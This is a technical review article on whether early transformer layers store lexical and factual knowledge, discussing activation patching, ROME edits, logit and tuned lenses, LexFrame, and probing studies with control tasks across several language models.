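# Early transformer layers as the place where lexical and factual knowledge is stored: the evidence for and against

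## What it means to say that a layer stores knowledge

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It passes the text through a stack of layers of the same design, usually a few dozen in the models that researchers study, and then assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Such models complete many factual sentences correctly even when the input does not contain the answer, so the answer must come from the weights, the numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, have not yet settled which weights in which layers supply it.

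Many studies find information about words in the early layers (roughly the first third of the stack), and some researchers have concluded that these layers store facts too. An engineer who knew which layer stored a fact could correct the fact by changing that layer, or could train only that layer. But "store" can mean several things, and evidence that a layer stores a fact in one sense may be weak evidence that it does in another.

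### One prompt, layer by layer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a capable model completes with "German". A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For each token the model looks up a vector, the embedding, in a table; GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position. Call the result at position $i$ the state $h_i^{(0)}$. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

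$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for position $i$ after layer $l$. The vector $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention layer, which moves information between positions by assigning weights to positions 1 to $i$ and taking the weighted sum of vectors computed from their hidden states. The vector $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately and takes $h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$ as input. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, runs the attention and MLP layers in parallel, so its MLP layer does not receive the attention output of the same layer. After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state at the final position, "is", into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

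Every layer adds to what is already there, so a hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, expand it to

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Whatever layer 3 adds to the residual stream at the position of "Merkel" remains there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. A researcher who finds a piece of information at layer 20 therefore knows only that it was added at or before that layer.

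### What a position can draw on

Decoder-only models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen apply a causal mask, which limits attention at position $i$ to positions 1 to $i$. The hidden states at "Angela" are therefore identical at every layer, whether the next word is "Merkel" or "Davis". The last token of the name, called the last subject token, is the first position where the whole name is available, which is one reason so many studies focus on it.

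The mask also makes word order matter. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation (mother tongue) comes before the name, so the hidden state at "Merkel" can already contain an answer specific to that relation. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the relation comes after the name, so the states at "Merkel" are the same as they would be in a sentence about her party or her birthplace. Anything the model adds about her there is independent of the relation, which it can use only at later positions. Earlier work that Hochman and colleagues review found that in such prompts the model can also retrieve facts at the relation's tokens and at the final token.

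It is unclear how much the order of subject and relation matters in practice. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) split its results on GPT-2 and GPT-J by word order and found that information about the subject reached the final position in the same range of layers either way. Cutting off attention to the relation did more damage when the relation came first, though the paper attributes this to a peculiarity of GPT-like models, which depend heavily on the first token. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong trend, except that in Llama 3.1 8B the processing of the name ended in later layers when the name came first. They had few such prompts, since most put the relation first. Relation-first prompts cannot by themselves show whether the model retrieves a general profile of Merkel whatever the question, or works out the answer because it has already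 processed the words "mother tongue".

### Weights and states, words and facts

In the strict sense, only weights store knowledge, because they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Hidden states exist for a single run and carry information that came from the weights or the prompt. If a prompt contains the sentence "Merkel's first language was German", the word "German" will be recoverable from later hidden states even in a model whose weights contain nothing about her. Meng and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments, replacing hidden states to find out where a fact passes through and rewriting weights to find out where it can be changed.

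The knowledge in question can be lexical or factual. Lexical knowledge covers which word or token is present, its form and its dictionary meaning. A factual association links a subject, a relation and an object, such as Angela Merkel, mother tongue and German. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws a similar distinction between conceptual and state-of-the-world understanding. Conceptual understanding brings the many descriptions of one thing under a single internal representation, while state-of-the-world understanding connects such representations through contingent facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player.

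The distinction between lexical and factual knowledge is not always clear. One of Beckmann and Queloz's descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge is "San Francisco's most famous landmark", and a model that recognises the bridge from that description is already using a fact about it. Conversely, "Merkel" looks like a German surname, so a model could answer "German" from the form of the name alone, with no stored association for this person. An experimenter who found that answer in an early layer might then mistake lexical information for factual knowledge.

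### Four claims and their tests

Suppose someone reports that layer 8 of a 32-layer model stores Angela Merkel's mother tongue. This could mean that a researcher can read the information from the hidden state at layer 8, that the model uses it there to produce its answer, that changing layer 8 can change the answer, or that only layer 8 holds the fact. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

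Reading a property from a layer requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from hidden states. To test whether people's mother tongues can be read from layer 8, a researcher collects the layer-8 states at the last token of many names, trains the probe on most of them with the correct languages as labels, and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the states contain something correlated with the property, but not whether the model's later layers use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class such evidence as a correlation and point out that a different concept, encoded in earlier layers, could affect both the states and the output. Because a probe is trained on labels, it can also learn some of the task itself, so its accuracy must be compared with a baseline.

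Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the Merkel prompt and on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English", then rerun the Gates prompt with the layer 8 states for his name replaced by those for Merkel's. If the output changes to "German", the patched states were sufficient to produce that answer. Patching from Gates into the Merkel run tests whether the original states were necessary. If the output is still "German", they were not. The two names must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Causal tracing, the variant that Meng and colleagues introduced, corrupts the subject with random noise and then restores single states.

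Restoring a component and corrupting it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a small imaginary circuit. If an output requires components A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, and corrupting A has no effect because B still produces it. Real models contain backup components of this second kind, which become active when the usual ones fail.

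All patching experiments have two further limitations. The restored state at layer 8 includes everything that layers 1 to 7 added in the uncorrupted run, so a strong effect at layer 8 does not show that layer 8 itself added the relevant information. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. When Heimersheim and Nanda swap Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads, the method finds the parts of the model that deal with the person but misses any that establish that the answer is a country.

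Researchers disagree about how much an intervention can show. Beckmann and Queloz point to an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in which amplifying a single direction in the hidden states, one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, led the model to describe itself as the bridge. They take this as evidence that the model uses the direction, and that the link is more than a correlation. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They hold that such steering finds a way to change behaviour, but that it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally take. The stricter standard seems right for claims about storage, since the bridge experiment amplified the direction to ten times its normal maximum, which makes it weak evidence about what happens in an ordinary run.

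To test whether a fact can be changed at a layer, researchers alter that layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer, then check that the new answer appears under other wordings and that unrelated facts stay the same. Meng and colleagues built ROME, which makes this kind of edit by writing a new association into one MLP layer. But an edit can succeed at a layer that didn't store the fact, because a change anywhere along the route from the name to the answer might override what earlier layers supplied. Hochman and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier finding, by Peter Hase and co-authors, that the best layers for editing often differ from those that localisation methods identify. In their explanation, an edit works if it changes a step that the computation needs, whether or not that step retrieves the fact.

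Exclusive storage is the hardest of the four to establish. It requires showing that the model loses the fact when the layer's contribution is removed, and that no other combination of layers can supply it. Joshi and colleagues stress that these are separate requirements and that standard patching meets neither. They see running patches in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, as one practical step towards the first. The second is open-ended because no search covers every combination of components. A claim of exclusive storage is much easier to refute, since one working alternative route is enough.

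These slips from weaker to stronger claims are common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They graded verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely by convention, so the figure measures wording more than error. The wording still matters because an engineer may rely on it when deciding which layer to edit.

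### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that facts sit in MLP layers in particular owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices with rows $k_i$ and $v_i$, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row $k_i$ acts as a key. The better the input matches it, the larger the coefficient on the matching value $v_i$, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP layer, in which the coefficient is a product of two terms, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

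Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, typically a shared last word. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 the patterns were mainly topics, such as television shows. Multiplying a value vector by the output embeddings gives a ranking of next tokens, so the researchers also checked whether each value's top token matched the actual next token in the passage that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

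For the early layers, this is evidence of stored lexical patterns but hardly any evidence of stored facts. It comes from one small model, with one annotator per key. Geva and colleagues also suggest that lower layers may use a different vector space, in which case their values would look meaningless when read through the output vocabulary. The key-value form does not imply one fact per key either. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every value in it. The analogy is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes retrieval of knowledge as one interpretation of the layer. Meng and colleagues adopted a variant in which the whole second matrix works as the memory and a key is a pattern over many neurons.

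### CounterFact

Many experiments on factual recall take their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to evaluate edits. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false object for the same subject and relation. One of their edits changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Each record includes rephrased prompts, to check whether the edit generalises beyond one sentence, and prompts about similar subjects for which the original object is correct. If the edit also changes the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine, it lacks specificity. Other prompts let the model write freely about the subject, so experimenters can check the text for consistency and repetition.

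Researchers also use the dataset as a source of prompts. Hochman and colleagues selected 2,000 prompts for each model, all with single-token answers that the model already predicted correctly. This sample is convenient, but it excludes facts that the model recalls unreliably and answers longer than one token.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

Models have different numbers of layers, so layer 15 can be just inside the first third of one model and past the middle of another.

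| Model | Layers | First third | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1–16 | 10% | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 1–9 | 18% | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1–10 | 16% | 31% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 1–9 | 18% | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 1–12 | 14% | 28% | 42% | 56% |

Each percentage is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Some authors count from zero, which shifts a layer's percentage by two to four points in these models. Some also count the embedding as a separate state, which gives Qwen3 8B 37 states.

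The verbal labels are less consistent than the numbers. Meng and colleagues attribute factual recall to "middle" layers, yet the strongest single state they report for GPT-2 XL is at layer 15 of 48, or 31% of the way up. They also call this location the "early site", because it comes before a second one near the output. The "lower" layers of Geva and colleagues run to layer 9 of 16, past the halfway point. A cut at one third is also a convention, and a model's behaviour may not change there. In Qwen3 8B, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped and repeated blocks of layers and located the boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of 36, or 17% and 69% of the way up.

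## Reading early layers through the model's vocabulary

Every hidden state in a model has the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can feed the state after layer 8 straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer 8. This method needs no labels or training. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens, named after the logits, the raw scores that the output layer turns into probabilities.

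### The logit lens on one prompt

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the method from the running sum in the residual stream. For one position in a model with $L$ layers, the final logits are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)\Big]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector for each token, its output embedding. The logit lens drops the sum, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing:

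$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big[h^{(l)}\big]\,W_U$$

A token gets a high score when the rescaled state points in roughly the same direction as its output embedding.

In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read one prompt this way in OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The prompt is "A review of Boulter's performance in The", and the model's top predictions for the next token are "Guardian" (probability 0.29) and "Times" (0.22). The readings below are the top tokens at the last position, "The". The right-hand column comes from the paper's method, LexFrame, which passes the state through a simplified version of the remaining layers.

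| Layer (of 32) | Logit lens | LexFrame, order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | oretical | New |
| 4 | oretical | Bill |
| 8 | nto | Bill |
| 12 | comparison | Times |
| 16 | orem | Guardian |
| 20 | odor | Guardian |
| 24, 28, 32 | Guardian | Guardian |

At layer 0 the state contains only the embedding of "The", and the logit lens returns "oretical", as in "Theoretical". At layers 16 and 20 it still returns fragments that would complete "Theorem" and "Theodor". These readings fit only the last token and are unrelated to reviews or newspapers. With the logit lens, the newspaper's name emerges between layers 20 and 24, or 63% to 75% of the way up. With LexFrame, it already appears at layer 16, so the depth at which an answer appears depends partly on the method.

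### Early readings in different models

The logit lens's reputation comes from GPT-2, where its predictions approach the final answer more or less steadily. Barez and colleagues write that predictions are usually diffuse in early layers and narrow with depth, with exceptions. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

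Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) quantify such differences in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, a critique of how psycholinguists use language models. Their measure, lexicality, is the share of the lens's top ten tokens that appear in a list of English words. They averaged it over 2,398 sentence openings for three models of similar size: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides. They count 13 layers in each model, presumably including the embedding.

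The curves hardly resemble each other. Pythia's starts very low, climbs quickly and levels off around layer 10 of 13. GPT-2's starts fairly high, rises somewhat, drops just before the end and jumps at the output. RoBERTa's starts high, falls around layers 6 to 8, where the decoded tokens are word fragments and punctuation, and then recovers. For a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, Pythia's top ten tokens at layer 2 were strings of brackets and other symbols, and one word, "course". GPT-2's list at layer 1 contained "the", "a", "an", "in" and "this".

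But a layer could score 100% on lexicality by returning the same ten common words for every prompt, so a high score doesn't show that the output reflects the prompt. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute Pythia's low initial score to its separate input and output embeddings, since the other two models use one matrix for both. This is plausible for the first layers, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because RoBERTa also shares its embeddings and its middle layers are less readable than its first. With so few models, differences in training data could also contribute.

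### Input and output embeddings

An early state starts out as an input embedding, and the logit lens compares it with output embeddings. "Tied" models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for both kinds of embedding. Pythia and Llama 3 use separate matrices. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied at 8 billion and above.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.012 between the two vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, where 1 would mean the same direction. Fitting a map from one space to the other removed only part of the mismatch. The best rotation raised the average cosine to 0.440, and an unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.574.

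In a model with tied embeddings, the state at layer 0 is close to the output embedding of the same token, so the logit lens tends to return the input. Gu and colleagues observed this in SmolLM3-3B, a tied model with 36 layers, where the lens at the embedding returned the input token at most positions. In OLMo3-7B, which is untied, it almost never did. If the lens shows "Merkel" at the position of "Merkel" in the first layers of a tied model, it may only be showing the identity of the input token, the most basic kind of lexical information, which the model hasn't overwritten yet.

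Lopardo and colleagues found that tying the input and output embeddings makes early states harder to translate into predictions. OLMo-1B exists in a tied and an untied version, and after linear alignment the tied matrix resembles the untied output embeddings (0.719) more than the untied input embeddings (0.525). They attribute this bias to the error signal from the output layer, which dominates early in training, and strengthening the signal from the input side did reduce it. The first layers of a tied model therefore have to work with vectors that training shaped mainly for the output. Even with a fitted translation, the predictions from the input layer differed from the final output by 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two versions were trained on different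 editions of the data, which may explain some of the gap, but Lopardo and colleagues report the same tendency in two other pairs of models.

A researcher can also compare early states with the input embeddings. *LatentLens* (2026) uses this as a baseline for reading image patches inside language models. In one randomly chosen example at layer 0, the nearest input embeddings were "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while the logit lens returned "cir", "faucet" and "rawn". The paper's own method finds the nearest states of words in context, and one of its matches was "the cat's tail is frizzy". Image patches differ from text, but the example shows that the same vector can look meaningless against one set of embeddings and sensible against another.

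### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to repair the logit lens by learning a separate translator for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for representational drift, a model's tendency to represent the same feature differently at different depths. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training on this target rather than on correct answers reduces the risk that the lens learns facts the model doesn't have.

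The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested. The logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the features the tuned lens uses. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, they removed the directions that most influenced the lens, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. However, layer 18 is well past the early layers, and in a related test on Pythia 160M, the lens and the model responded less similarly at earlier layers.

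Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. At layer 1 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. The logit lens produced the bracket strings in the smaller Pythia-160M, and the difference is probably due more to the lens than to the model's size. When a layer's state contains little that the tuned lens can use, the lens can keep its training error low by returning common tokens, so "the" at layer 1 may be a product of that training. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and argue that its readings do represent information in early layers.

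They also read factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". When the answer had several tokens, the first token reached the top ranks at a much later layer than the second and third. They explain the absence of facts in early readings by saying that knowledge is stored in the middle MLP layers. But they take this claim from earlier work, including Geva et al. and Meng et al., so it adds no independent evidence against early storage.

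### Lexical reference frames

Researchers still use both lenses, but usually more cautiously. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers because readings from early layers can be poorly calibrated. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) combines its readings with interventions on the same states. Other methods insert a state into a second prompt and have the model describe it in words.

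Gu and colleagues go further and question whether any fixed translation can work at intermediate layers. For a given state there is a direction that raises the final score of "German" fastest, relative to the average token. They call it the token's lexical readout:

$$b_l(v) = J_l^{\top}(w_v - \bar{w})$$

Here $w_v$ is the output embedding of token $v$, $\bar{w}$ is the average output embedding, and $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final normalised state with respect to the state at layer $l$. The later layers attend to the rest of the prompt, so $J_l$, and therefore the readout, changes from one text to the next. A lens instead uses a fixed direction for each token and layer.

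The proof of the resulting limit is short. Let $\hat{b}_1, \dots, \hat{b}_m$ be the readouts of one token in $m$ texts, scaled to length 1, with mean $\bar{b}$. For any fixed direction $r$ of length 1, the average cosine with the readouts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r^{\top}\hat{b}_i = r^{\top}\bar{b} \le \lVert\bar{b}\rVert$$

As the number of texts grows, $\lVert\bar{b}\rVert^2$ approaches $\kappa$, the average cosine between readouts from different texts, so no lens can have an average cosine above $\sqrt{\kappa}$. Halfway through the layers, this limit is 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The bound applies only to directions, so a lens fitted to the model's output could still predict the next token well. Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of their tests because it is trained on the same output they use for scoring.

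Their alternative, LexFrame, runs the state through the model's remaining layers but limits how often information can pass between positions. Order 0 replaces all further attention with a typical output, estimated from other text. Order 1 allows one round of attention to the preceding tokens. The order 1 reading matches the model's top token in more than 90% of cases from layer 18 of 36 onward in SmolLM3 and from layer 17 of 32 onward in OLMo3. The lenses they tested don't reach 50% until layer 35 in SmolLM3 and layer 30 in OLMo3. LexFrame's readings are weakest in the first third of the layers. At the embedding, the order 1 reading matches the top token in 42% of cases in SmolLM3 and 39% in OLMo3.

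Those last figures are easy to misread because LexFrame sends the state through the later MLP layers, which may hold the facts. If it returned "German" from the embeddings of the Merkel prompt, the answer could have come from the weights of any later layer. With no limit on attention, the frame reproduces the model's output at every layer, including layer 0, but this doesn't mean that the embedding table contains everything the model knows. Gu and colleagues accept that a reading is informative only if it leaves out part of the remaining computation. Even so, LexFrame is better suited to showing what the rest of the model can do with a state than to showing which layer stores a fact.

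They also found that the logit lens gets worse as a model trains. The average distance between its predictions and the model's output grew from 2.32 to 5.66 nats over OLMo3's trained checkpoints and from 4.82 to 29.06 nats over SmolLM3's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Readings that looked sensible in GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to what the lens will show in recent models.

### From a reading to a claim about the layer

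A word that appears under the lens may play no part in the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the information they rely on may never appear as the top token. Gu and colleagues tested the lens by removing what a single layer had added at one position, letting the model finish, and recording the change in the predicted token's score. The logit lens's estimates of these contributions had a correlation of just 0.08 with the measured changes in SmolLM3 and 0.14 in OLMo3. The lens misses most of a layer's effect because that effect passes through later layers.

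Some lens readings agree with the results of interventions. Gupta and colleagues inserted states from a sentiment task into multiple-choice questions in Pythia-6.9B. After insertions in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This depth closely matched the layer at which the valid options filled the top ranks in the tuned lens. The experiment supports using the lens to estimate when the model settles on a type of answer, but it didn't test when the model retrieves a fact.

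Unreadable output is equally weak evidence that information is missing. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different inputs lead to different hidden states in transformer language models, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2 and that the difficulty is recovering the text efficiently. So Pythia's bracket strings at layer 2 don't mean that the sentence has been lost. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that, from the first layer on, all three models tended to assign higher probabilities to the sentence endings people gave most often than to those people gave rarely. The popular endings may simply be more common words, but a list of the top ten tokens would not have shown even this difference in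 probability.

Invertibility also makes "the information is present" a very weak claim. If the states for "Angela Merkel" determine the name, a decoder with its own knowledge of German politicians could produce "German" from the first layer, and the fact would come from the decoder. The same risk exists with trained probes, but it is smaller.

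## Probing for word identity at each layer

A trained probe can itself learn part of the information it is meant to detect. For example, a probe trained on thousands of labelled words to tell nouns from verbs may learn which words are nouns. It could then classify each word from its identity alone, so its accuracy would be high at any layer whose hidden state still encodes that identity, even if the model had never computed the part of speech.

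### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for this problem. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same in every sentence. If "dog" draws the label "preposition", it counts as a preposition throughout. No pattern connects the labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

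$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers studied in this field. A linear probe on the first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which would help a probe memorise the random labels.

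A small example shows what selectivity can detect when the label is the word itself. The forms "walk", "walked" and "walking" belong to one dictionary word, and "jump", "jumped" and "jumping" belong to another. The real task is to say which dictionary word a form belongs to. In the control task, a coin toss decides the label of each form. Suppose the probe can recognise the exact form of 80 words in a test of 100, and so gets those 80 right on both tasks. If the states for the other 20 reveal the dictionary word but not the exact form, the probe gets all 20 right on the real task and about 10 on the control task, so selectivity is 100% − 90% = 10 points. If those states reveal nothing, the probe guesses about 10 of the 20 correctly on each task, and selectivity is 90% − 90% = 0. If the probe could recognise all 100 forms, it would score 100% on both tasks, and selectivity would be zero however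 closely the model grouped "walk" with "walked".

Control tasks drew criticism early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed label in the control task, so a probe that only memorises would do best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain what the control task requires. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The second objection matters most for word identity, because the control task requires exactly that information and early hidden states usually contain it.

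### Lexemes and inflections in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, carried out the broadest of these probing studies, with 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters and texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They trained probes to predict each word's lexeme (the dictionary word, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (the grammatical form, such as plural or past tense). For words that the tokenizer splits, they used the hidden state at the last fragment. At each layer they trained a linear probe and a small MLP probe with 64 hidden units, then repeated the training with a random label for each word form.

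In English, the linear probe's lexeme accuracy starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and is lower at the last layer in every model. The table gives its accuracy at five depths for five of the models, with selectivity in brackets.

| Model | 0% (embedding) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.86 (0.09) | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.67 (0.13) | 0.56 (0.11) | 0.51 (0.10) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.91 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.17) | 0.69 (0.16) | 0.61 (0.14) |
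| Pythia-6.9B | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.12) | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.83 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.14) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.79 (0.13) | 0.80 (0.15) | 0.82 (0.14) | 0.75 (0.12) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 (−0.01) | 0.95 (0.10) | 0.77 (0.12) | 0.81 (0.13) | 0.78 (0.10) |

Lexeme selectivity is close to zero in the embeddings of the larger models but reaches 0.18 in higher layers in English. That is still low, but Li and Subramani describe it as close to zero at all depths. Inflection accuracy in English stays above 0.9 at almost every depth, and inflection selectivity is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, though it is only 0.02 to 0.13 in the embeddings of the English models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

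The gap between the two properties comes partly from the tasks. The English dataset has 8 inflection categories and 7,848 lexemes. A label such as "past tense" covers many forms with something in common, so the real inflection labels are much easier to learn than random ones. A typical lexeme has only one or two forms, so learning its label is nearly the same task as learning a random label for each form. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the number of classes and the rarity of many words could explain part of the difference.

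The MLP probes were usually a little more accurate on lexemes than the linear probes, but less selective. Halfway up BERT Base, the MLP probe raised lexeme accuracy from 0.67 to 0.81 but lowered selectivity from 0.13 to 0.07. Li and Subramani attributed the extra accuracy largely to memorisation. However, a probe can memorise a label for each word form only if it can still tell the forms apart, so the result also suggests that the middle layers retain the word's identity in a way that a linear probe does not detect.

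### A lexicon or a copy of the token

The claim that early layers hold a lexicon presumably means that they store entries linking each word form to its relatives and its meaning. High lexeme accuracy is only weak evidence for this when selectivity is near zero. At the embedding of Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scores 0.864 on real lexemes and 0.867 on random labels. It recovers the dictionary word of "walked" no better than an arbitrary number that the experimenters attached to "walked". For both tasks, the probe needs only the token's identity, which the embedding table supplies before the first layer runs.

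This doesn't prove that a lexicon is absent. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that researchers cannot tell what the probe has relied on, and the "walk" and "jump" example shows how a probe that recognises every form would hide any grouping. The number of forms per lexeme also limits what the test can show. The table compares the six languages using the linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B. The first column gives the average number of word forms per lexeme in the dataset, and the last gives the highest selectivity among the five reported depths.

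| Language | Forms per lexeme | Accuracy at 0% | Accuracy at 25% | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.480 | 0.942 | 0.113 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.131 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.541 | 0.943 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.315 | 0.960 | 0.222 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.531 | 0.974 | 0.014 |

In Chinese, almost every lexeme has a single form, so the real task and the control task are practically the same and selectivity has to be near zero. In the other languages, selectivity rises with the number of forms per lexeme, except in Turkish. The Turkish dataset is the smallest, and a quarter of the way through the layers the linear probe learned the control task's random labels with an accuracy of 0.976, which left little room for the real task to score higher. With the smaller MLP probe, Turkish selectivity in the same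 model reached 0.128.

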